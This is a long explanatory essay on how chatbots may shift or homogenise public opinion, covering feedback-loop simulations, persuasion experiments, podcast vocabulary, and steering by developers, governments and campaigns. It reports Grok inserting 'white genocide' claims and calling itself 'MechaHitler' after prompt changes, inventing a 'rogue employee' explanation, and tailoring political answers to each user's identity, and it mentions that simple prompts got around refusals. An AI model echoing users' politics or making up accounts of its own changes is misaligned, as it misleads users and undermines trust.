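To test whether opinions expressed in words would behave like the numbers, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 users and an authority the users consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They were whether population decline would benefit future generations, whether US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis, the quality of public discourse since Donald Trump's first election, and a court ruling on campaign spending.

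In each round, the users consulted the authority, which drew its opinions from the group, and then updated their own opinions. A larger model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg simulation, the users started in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

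The instructions may explain much of this. They described the authority as an expert, told each user how much to trust it, and kept opinions under ten words. They also forbade users to call the issue complex and required them to take an "unambiguous stance", which would push opinions towards the ends of the scale even without a feedback loop.

The same model also played everyone, so the users might have converged on a view it already favored. Qiu and colleagues report no comparison in which the authority's opinions were fixed and independent of the users, which could have tested this. The simulation therefore shows that artificial users can converge under these conditions, but not that the loop caused the convergence.

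An earlier version shows how much the design can matter. Simulated users consulted a chatbot tutor and added what they learned to a shared list of 100 statements. Research integrity took over the list in one of three runs, and the thalamus, a part of the brain, took over in another. But the list had a fixed length, so new entries pushed out the ones users had ranked lowest. When Qiu and colleagues removed the limit, the lock-in disappeared, and they discarded the design.

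### What people wrote to ChatGPT around updates

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a separate website during one year. If updated models reinforce beliefs they learned from users, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, and this decline should speed up after each update.

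The researchers used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages tended to be, on a scale from 0 (all concepts identical) to 1 (all unrelated). The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

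Overall, diversity on these value-laden concepts fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant (p < .05). Qiu and colleagues consider whether people moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, or found more uses for the chatbots as they got to know them. They don't think a shift of work between models fully accounts for the difference in value-laden concepts.

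The evidence around updates is more consistent. The researchers tested whether the slope of the trend in diversity changed suddenly on the day the website switched to a new version. On the main measure, the slope decreased at all three switches for which they had data, again with p < .05. The evidence is weakest for the last GPT-3.5 update, where only two of the six measures showed a significant decrease in slope and one showed an increase that narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

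A sudden bend is better evidence than a gradual decline, since most other influences on what people write change smoothly. But everyone who used a given model switched versions on the same day, so no control group kept the old version. If the new version was better at some tasks, people might have started using it more for those tasks, which would change the mix of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. The data also don't show that the new versions had learned users' opinions, so even a real effect of the updates could have come from some other change to the models.

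Different people may have been using the site after updates. Qiu and colleagues partly addressed this by following the most active 1% of users and comparing each person's messages before and after updates. Updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were significant. On the main measure, p was .07, and on another it was .98, which is no evidence of an effect.

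Even a reliable fall in diversity would be only an indirect sign of lock-in, because the measure tracks what people write about, not their opinions about it. Two users arguing opposite sides of the death penalty may mention the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occur. They suggest, for example, that developers run a randomised experiment or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the answers some people receive.

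### Bias that passes from people to an AI and back

The psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot avoided some of these problems in experiments where they controlled what the AI learned and who used it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

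The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on those judgements, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. A new set of participants judged groups of faces, saw the system's answer after each of their own, and could change their response. Before they saw any of its answers, they chose "more sad" 50% of the time. By the end, they chose it 61% of the time in their initial responses, before seeing the system's answer to the same faces, so they had evidently absorbed the bias and were not just copying.

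The system exaggerated the bias because the judgements it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces give no clue to the answer, a system will be right most often by always choosing the more common label. A chatbot might similarly turn a slim majority view into a standard answer on a question where people disagree unpredictably, though this experiment did not involve a chatbot.

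To test whether people would also amplify the bias, Glickman and Sharot replaced the AI with humans who had seen the first group's judgements. These people chose "more sad" 55% of the time, statistically no different from the first group, and the participants who later saw their answers did not become more biased. When the researchers labelled the AI's answers as human, or human answers as AI, participants ended up choosing "more sad" 55% of the time. Both the stronger bias in the AI's answers and people's deference to what they believed was an AI therefore seem to have contributed to the 61%.

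The same process can make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and then saw the estimates of three algorithms. One algorithm was always correct, and working with it reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Another, whose estimates were about 25 points too high, raised people's estimates by only 2 points on average. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures.

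These experiments cover one pass through the loop, from people to an AI to other people. The researchers did not retrain the AI on the final group's judgements, so we can't tell whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded. Nobody told participants the right answers either, so they had little to check the AI against. People who use a chatbot to learn about inflation, by contrast, can compare its answer with their shopping bills.

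### Does trust grow with the audience?

According to the threshold formula, the more users a chatbot has, the less weight it has to give each user's belief for the echo to grow. With a million users who each trust the chatbot to degree 0.2, that weight only has to exceed five millionths. But Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. For example, a reader may learn less from a poll of five million people than from a private conversation with five friends. Lock-in may therefore be less certain with a large audience than the formula suggests.

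If the chatbot gives its users a fixed total weight S, however many there are, then λ1 is S/(N − 1). The number of users cancels out, and the echo grows only if Sλ2 is greater than 1. At a λ2 of 0.2, the chatbot would have to give all its users together more than five times the weight of one user's belief. That condition is still easy to meet for a system that learns mainly from its users, but adding more users no longer makes it easier.

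Kalla's field experiment, in which eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's opinions, suggests that λ2 is small for a contested policy. If λ2 were 0.01, S would have to exceed 100 for lock-in to occur. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate either quantity for a real chatbot, so their theorem shows when lock-in would occur but not whether we are close to it.

### When people also talk to each other

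The users in Qiu and colleagues' model hear only from the chatbot, whereas real people also hear from friends and colleagues. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied a loop that includes such conversations. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages her belief with those of the people she listens to and with an AI's answer. The AI's answer follows the population's beliefs according to

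next answer = ρ × current answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs,

where a ρ close to 1 means that the AI updates slowly. Everyone eventually agrees. The AI helps if their shared belief ends up closer to the plain average of all the original evidence than it would have been without the AI.

Conversation can distort beliefs even without AI. Suppose a population's majority is three times the size of its minority. The majority's evidence should count for 75% of the final belief, but if the two groups rarely talk to each other, it can count for almost 90%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an AI makes this distortion worse if the majority's share of its training weight exceeds π²/(π² + 1), where π is the ratio of the groups' sizes. Here π is 3, so the threshold is 90%.

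Giving the minority extra weight is not a reliable remedy. When people rely only lightly on the AI, the extra weight improves the shared belief if the groups are moderately segregated. It overcorrects if the groups mix freely and fails if they hardly mix at all.

A developer can't know exactly how segregated a population is or which groups rely most on its chatbot, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that would improve beliefs across a range of cases. Their main result is that a range of such weights exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but there are practically none if it updates too quickly, because the AI then keeps relearning distortions it has just helped to spread. Acemoglu and colleagues don't calculate which side of this threshold today's chatbots are on. That would depend on how often developers retrain them compared with how quickly opinions spread between people.

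Acemoglu and colleagues also find that several specialised AIs, each learning about one topic from the people who know it first-hand, improve beliefs on every topic. Replacing them with a single general AI worsens beliefs about at least one topic. This advantage partly follows from the assumption that each specialised AI learns only from well-informed people, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

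Their model can't show whether later evidence would dislodge a false belief, because nobody in it receives evidence after the start. But it gives reason to doubt that people will correct a chatbot's mistakes by talking to each other. If they mostly talk to people like themselves, their conversations can introduce the distortions that the chatbot then amplifies.

### Fact-checking and other sources of knowledge

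Qiu and colleagues leave open how strongly fact-checking and models' independent knowledge would counteract the loop. In their equations, extra evidence alone is not enough to stop it. If every resident of the town tested their water ten times a week, their first estimates would be more accurate, but their evidence would still grow at a steady rate while the echo grew exponentially.

In this model, fact-checking prevents lock-in if it changes how much people trust what they hear. A resident who learns that the chatbot's figure came from her neighbours' kits and her own can stop treating it as independent confirmation. Real-world evidence can also be far more decisive than another imprecise reading. A laboratory test that finds dangerous levels of lead should outweigh any number of home kits, and people who fall ill may stop believing the water is safe, however often a chatbot has said it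 is.

A model's independent knowledge makes lock-in less likely by reducing the weight of users' opinions in its answers. If a computer checks the solutions used in training, as it can in mathematics, this weight, λ1, is close to zero and a popular mistake cannot enter the loop. Lock-in is more plausible on personal and moral questions, where no such check exists and people have little decisive evidence of their own.

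## Do small effects add up across a population?

Whether small effects add up across a population depends much more on whether people shift in the same direction than on how many people are affected. Suppose 100 million people use chatbots, and each user's opinion of a new tax moves by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If each person is independently as likely to move up as down, the shifts nearly cancel, and average opinion typically changes by 2/√100,000,000, or 0.0002 points. If everyone moves the same way, it changes by 2 points.

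Most real cases lie in between. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's shifts, with 0 for independent shifts and 1 for identical ones. If N people each move by d points and neither direction is more likely in advance, the average typically changes by

d × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With the same numbers, a correlation of 0.01 gives a change of 0.2 points, a thousand times more than independent shifts would. Doubling the audience would barely alter this figure, because adding people makes independent shifts cancel more completely but does not reduce a shared one.

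*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) suggests how chatbots' effects on different users could be correlated. Most people who use language models use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update that changes how one of these handles a subject could push many people's beliefs in the same direction. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate the size of such a push, but Princeton's audits of ChatGPT suggest that the slant users share is much larger than the slant tailored to each of them. Competition between chatbots would cancel a shared slant only if rival products leaned in different directions, and all five newer models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested leaned liberal overall.

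Identical answers can still move people in opposite directions. If a chatbot's position on the tax is 50, it may draw someone at 80 down and someone at 20 up. The average stays the same, but opinions become more alike.

### How large could the total be?

We can get a rough ceiling on a chatbot's effect across a population by multiplying the share of people it reaches by its effect on each of them. The table shows this estimate for US adults, using the usage figures and experimental effects reported earlier.

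| Scenario | Share of adults reached | Effect on those reached | Shift in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chatbot covertly argues for one side of a policy for eight weeks | 49% | 1 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Everyone who uses a chatbot for election information has one openly persuasive conversation | 8% | 21 pp | 1.7 pp |
| The same conversations, a month later | 8% | 7.6 to 8.8 pp | 0.6 to 0.7 pp |

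The covert scenario requires every developer to promote the same side. It also applies the result of Kalla's field experiment to people the experiment did not cover. His chatbot argued against each participant's view, so across a population it would have pushed people both ways. A developer promoting one side could convert only the people who disagreed with it. If those people made up half of users, the shift would be about 0.25 percentage points.

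However, the 1 pp estimate is imprecise. Given the rough margin of error described earlier, the true effect could be as large as a third of that of an open conversation, or about 7 pp. The covert scenario would then shift the population by 3.4 pp, or half that if only opponents could be persuaded. The table's estimate is therefore the most likely value under generous assumptions about reach, but not a strict upper limit.

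The open-conversation scenario is even less realistic. People who ask a chatbot for a candidate's position have not agreed to a debate, and many would leave if it started one. The scenario also assumes that nobody hears the other side. Even if rival chatbots argued for opposing sides, their effects might not cancel exactly, because the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments were considerably more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. The experiments covered only two issues, so this difference could be due to the issues rather than the parties.

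Even the smallest of these shifts looks large compared with the margin of a close election. Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.2 pp in 2020 and Wisconsin by 0.6 pp. Donald Trump won Wisconsin by 0.9 pp in 2024 and the national popular vote by 1.5 pp. Poland's 2025 presidential run-off was decided by 1.8 pp. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, one lost and one gained, so a 0.5 pp shift would change it by 1 pp.

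However, the effects in the table come from policy questions, and support for well-known candidates is harder to change. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by only 3.9 points. If likely Trump voters made up half of the 8% and all of them had that conversation, average support for Harris among US adults would rise by about 0.16 points. Few of these shifts would change a vote, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 still prefers Trump. Even so, AEI, a Washington think tank, reports in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the 3.9-point effect was about four times that of the average political advert tested in 2016 and 2020.

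A chatbot could therefore decide a very close election without changing public opinion much, but so could a late advert or bad weather.

### Is attention the real limit?

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the best messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. A message that is half as persuasive as its rival but reaches 100 times as many people has 50 times the impact.

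In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of this kind of persuasion. In one experiment, talking to a chatbot and watching a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 pp immediately and 5 pp five weeks later. To test recruitment outside an experiment, the researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to chat. They got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 pp, it takes 20 of them to gain one supporter, which costs $74. Offering people $1 to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting paid survey-takers reduced it to $48. The estimate for a YouTube video advert was $100.

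Chatbots look cheaper here largely because the estimates for them assume that their entire experimental effect would persist in the real world, while the $100 estimate for the video advert assumes that only 1% would. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain when people are less attentive, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, which would bring the advert's cost down to about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost roughly $340 to $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well chatbots would work.

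Getting people to talk to the chatbot was a bigger obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of those who saw it. Newer chatbots are more persuasive, and in the 2026 experiments they had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video. An improvement of that size would raise the total to about 86,000 votes. Getting 10% of viewers to talk to the chatbot would raise the total more than tenfold.

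Several researchers whose experiments found large effects agree that people's attention is hard to get. David Rand, who worked on the three-country election experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot. In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, the researchers who tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people say that long conversations full of information persuade best but may also be the hardest to bring about. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult because most people will continue to see little political news, however widely they use AI.

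This argument is convincing for campaigns, which have to find an audience, but less so for developers, who already have one. A company whose chatbot answers questions every day does not need to buy adverts, and its users have chosen to read the chatbot's answers. For now, its influence is limited mainly by how often a given subject comes up, but that limit could loosen quickly if people started to get more of their news from chatbots.

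### What chatbots replace

The multiplication above also uses the chatbots' effect relative to hearing no argument. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a 2026 essay by Tappin, argues for comparing chatbots with whatever they replace. If a campaign uses a chatbot to reach voters it would otherwise have shown a video, only the difference between their effects matters. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the chatbots' effect was 6.8 pp larger than the video's. If all of the 8% would otherwise have watched the video, switching them to a chatbot would shift the population by about 0.5 pp rather than 1.7 pp.

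An effect can even change from positive to negative depending on what chatbots are compared with. In AISI's trials, people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines. Tappin also cites comparisons with material written by scientific experts, where the results were mixed and chatbots sometimes left people with less accurate beliefs. A population may therefore know about as much as before if chatbots replace search engines, but may know less if they replace expert advice. Much of this research used older versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison with experts in particular may have changed.

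Tappin also points out that mass adoption changes the alternatives to chatbots. Someone who would have called a friend may find the friend busy with a chatbot. An experiment that takes chatbots away from a few people would not reproduce life in a society without them, because everyone around those people would still be using chatbots.

### Can many small effects make a large one?

Experiments on television, adverts and friends tend to find small effects on attitudes, yet attitudes to race, religion and family size differ enormously between countries and generations. In *The Paradox of Small Effects*, Cunningham (2023) proposes that this is because each experiment tests only a tiny share of the people and media that influence someone over a lifetime. For example, a student's randomly assigned roommate may have little effect on his politics, while all the people he has ever known may together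 have a large effect.

This explanation requires some effects to last a long time, and the effects of chatbot conversations mostly fade. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion by 0.5 pp every month and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The total approaches

0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.4),

or about 0.8 pp. Without fading, it would reach 6 pp within a year. The true total would probably be somewhat above 0.8 pp, because the long follow-up of the expert-persuader experiments suggests that fading slows down. The calculation also assumes that the twelfth nudge works as well as the first. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that scholars have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate in this way. For chatbots the nearest test is Kalla's field experiment, which found no large build-up.

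Cunningham suggests another possibility, that people respond to the average of what they see and hear rather than the total. One more slanted answer would then have almost no effect, but replacing most of someone's sources with a chatbot could have a large one. If so, the chatbot's share of everything a person reads and hears matters more than the number of slanted answers. That share is still small for news, since only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey call AI their main source.

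Large effects pose the opposite problem, since they can imply more variation than we observe. Cunningham cites Tosh and colleagues' discussion of a study in which reading words related to old age supposedly slowed people's walking by 13%. If many everyday words had such effects, walking speed would vary wildly from day to day. By the same reasoning, if ordinary conversations shifted opinions by 21 percentage points, as the experimental ones do, we would expect polls on familiar policies to be far less stable than they are. Either such conversations are rare in ordinary life or their effects largely cancel and fade.

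Some estimates of the total effect are not based on measurements. UnHerd (2026) criticises a simulation in which each artificial user's new opinion was 80% their old one and 20% the chatbot's. If all users got the same answer, this formula would shrink the differences between them by a fifth after one conversation, whatever the subject. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation is not evidence of how much real chatbots change people's minds.

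### Are people starting to sound alike?

Chatbots could also make people less varied in how they think and write, even if average opinion doesn't change. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that chatbots make people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. Models are trained to predict probable continuations, so they produce common phrases and ideas more often than rare ones, and post-training tends to narrow the range further. In one experiment the paper describes, Indian participants who used an AI's suggestions to write about subjects such as food wrote more like Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols.

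If different companies' models also give similar answers, switching between them won't restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Across many open-ended prompts, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if the models had nothing in common.

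*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this interpretation. It reanalyzed the metaphors and found one dominant image and many less common, distinct alternatives, rather than two clusters. The original study had also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. Of the pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded the original study's similarity threshold. The models also gave more varied answers when asked for variety. The critique does not settle whether the models are unusually alike, but it shows that the earlier measure exaggerated their similarity.

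Similar answers matter only if people adopt them. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes experiments in which stories written with AI help were rated as more creative than stories written without it, but were also more alike. It also cites three studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety of ideas as essays by GPT-4 did. Those studies compared people's work with a model's, so they don't measure what happens when people use a model for help. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of the research it reviews has the same limitation.

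The effect on variety seems to depend heavily on how people use AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), metaphors became more alike when an AI supplied the ideas, but stayed varied when people supplied the ideas and the AI only polished the wording. A population could therefore write in a more uniform style while continuing to disagree. This is consistent with an analysis of 880,000 texts, summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), in which style converged while core content stayed the same.

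### From "delve" to beliefs

The clearest evidence of an effect on a whole population concerns spoken words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended. They first identified words that ChatGPT favours when it edits human writing, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". To estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT does not favour and that had followed a similar trend before its release in November 2022.

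Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this estimate predicted, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The rise was weaker outside science, education and business. In a sample covering all subjects, the rise for "delve" was 9%, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

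An experiment with 496 people showed how small effects could add up across a population. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

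Use of "delve" later fell, and by early 2026 it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. People had begun to mock the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. Yakura and colleagues can't fully separate these causes, but both suggest that a shared influence can reverse once people notice it, though a slant in how a chatbot describes a strike or a vaccine would be harder to notice than an overused word.

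The podcast study doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. Two speakers can both "delve" into abortion law and reach opposite conclusions. People also have little reason to resist a new synonym, whereas they might lose friends if they changed their minds about abortion. None of the studies above detected chatbots shifting a whole population's beliefs, and Sourati and colleagues say there is a lack of long-term research following the same people's thinking.

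Such a shift could easily go unnoticed. A pollster would need two random samples of about 77,000 people each to measure a change of 0.5 percentage points with a margin of error no larger than that. With samples of 5,000, roughly the size of Pew's surveys of US adults, the margin is about 2 points. Even if polls measured the change perfectly, it could come from the economy, a war or social media rather than chatbots.

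To isolate the effect of chatbots, researchers could copy the logic of the podcast study. Before a developer updated its model, researchers would measure how the new version's answers differed from the old one's and predict which beliefs should change, and in which direction. They would then track those beliefs alongside similar ones on which the answers had not changed. A developer could provide better evidence by introducing the update in randomly chosen towns first. Choosing whole towns would be better than choosing individuals because users talk to their neighbours. If people in the control group picked up the new beliefs second-hand, the effect would look smaller than it was.

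## Who could steer a population through a chatbot?

A developer can change what hundreds of millions of people read by editing a few lines of text. Governments can order or pay developers to make such changes. Campaigns, advertisers and propagandists mostly have to run their own chatbots or publish text that other companies' chatbots will find.

### Developers: the Grok cases of 2025

The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. In February 2025, X users discovered that a change to the system prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed the change on an employee who had come from OpenAI.

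At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as business software and a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the behaviour the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The following night, in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but did not say who had made it. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock. Grok also generated text attributing the change to a "rogue employee", but this is not evidence, since a chatbot has no record of who edits its prompt.

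In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", repeating stereotypes about Jews and recommending Hitler as the person to deal with them, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. xAI noticed the posts that morning and disabled Grok's text replies later that day.

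NPR linked the behaviour to the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI removed that Tuesday. xAI gave a different explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, be engaging and not worry about offending people. According to xAI, these stayed live for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist users. A week later, xAI brought back a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers, which suggests that it believed its own explanation. Outsiders can't check that explanation without the company's records.

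Other changes to Grok were more deliberate but less spectacular. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns, according to New England Public Media (2025).

The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, though about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). A version for businesses that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral answers (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). So the prompts made a large difference, but they gave xAI imprecise control. Musk complained in a post that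 he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (quoted by Maginative, 2025).

### How Grok leans now

The results of later tests of Grok's politics seem to conflict. In a *Washington Post* test of six models, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning answers 40% of the time, more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that one exception was trans rights, where Grok took only the right-leaning side, in line with Musk's public position.

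The user's identity explains part of the disagreement. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with six chatbots. Each scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

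When Grok 3 took a position in February 2026, its answers matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. In July, Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, averaging 0.8 with the strongest of them, but it gave strongly liberal users answers between about 4 and 5. Its answers on climate change also varied with the user, averaging 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user revealed no identity and 6.8 for strong sceptics.

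Grok's web search results also matter. In October 2026, researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The researchers used the interface for software developers. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused the same request, though Parikh said simple prompts could get around the refusals.

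Parikh then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, but Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. This suggests that Grok's Republican lean came mostly from what it searched for and found. It could also have come from instructions, because each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or word fragments) that the researchers could not see or remove.

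### Why a slight change is harder to catch

People could notice the May 2025 change to Grok without statistics, because a lecture about South Africa under a picture of a dog is obviously out of place. Grok also posted its replies in public, where journalists could compare them. A subtler change would be harder to notice, because most chatbot conversations are private and a slightly slanted answer looks like any other.

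Suppose a developer raised the share of its chatbot's answers on immigration that favour tighter controls from 50% to 70%. An auditor would need about 90 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If the share rose only to 52%, she would need about 9,800 from each. Software can easily collect that many, but she would also have to pick the right topic and have answers saved from before the change. Grok 3 is no longer available, so Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because earlier conversations had been saved.

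An auditor could also miss a large change by looking only at the average. If we count refusals to take a position as neutral, Grok 3 averaged 5.1 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.7, but the newer version had stopped agreeing with liberals. To find this, she has to pose as different kinds of user.

Published system prompts help the public check for steering. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a method for detecting ideological steering, using Grok 4's prompt as the neutral baseline. But developers can also change a model through further training, which leaves nothing for the public to read. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed.

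A chatbot's answers can also change without anyone steering them. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers who repeatedly questioned chatbots during the 2024 US presidential campaign found changes over time in the traits the models associated with each candidate. An audit can therefore show that a model changed, but it usually can't show why. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, from training instructions, internal messages or an employee willing to talk. The Grok tests also measured answers rather than readers' beliefs, so we don't know how many people those answers persuaded.

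### Governments

Governments can control many developers at once through the law. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets a test for this, in which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Because of the second requirement, a developer can't comply by making its chatbot refuse everything about Chinese politics. The chatbot has to give answers that comply with the rules on many sensitive subjects, and users will find these harder to recognise as censorship than refusals.

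The effects reach users abroad, because Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from China's DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The center is part of a rival government, so independent replications would be stronger evidence. China has since added rules on labelling and on chatbots that simulate personalities, while the United States has no comparable federal law, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*.

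The US government has used its buying power to influence chatbots. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of those models must not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance issued in December 2025 told agencies to put these requirements into contracts. The order doesn't cover the chatbots that the public uses, but it could still affect them, because developers may prefer to train one model for everyone.

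So far, there is little sign of this. In the *Washington Post* test, GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning answers to 80% of the questions, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. The test doesn't show whether the order contributed to Gemini's balance. "Neutral" is open to interpretation, so an official who decides whether a model qualifies could push its answers in one direction.

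Unlike most laws and contracts, private pressure on a company is not public. Comparing a chatbot's answers across languages can hint at such pressure. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English. The gap shows that the chatbot treated Russian speakers differently, but it doesn't show that any government asked for this.

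### Campaigns and advertisers

A campaign can write the instructions for its own chatbot, but it has to find people willing to talk to it. In the 2026 midterms, several US campaigns sent voters text messages from AI agents. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, a rate of about 1.7%.

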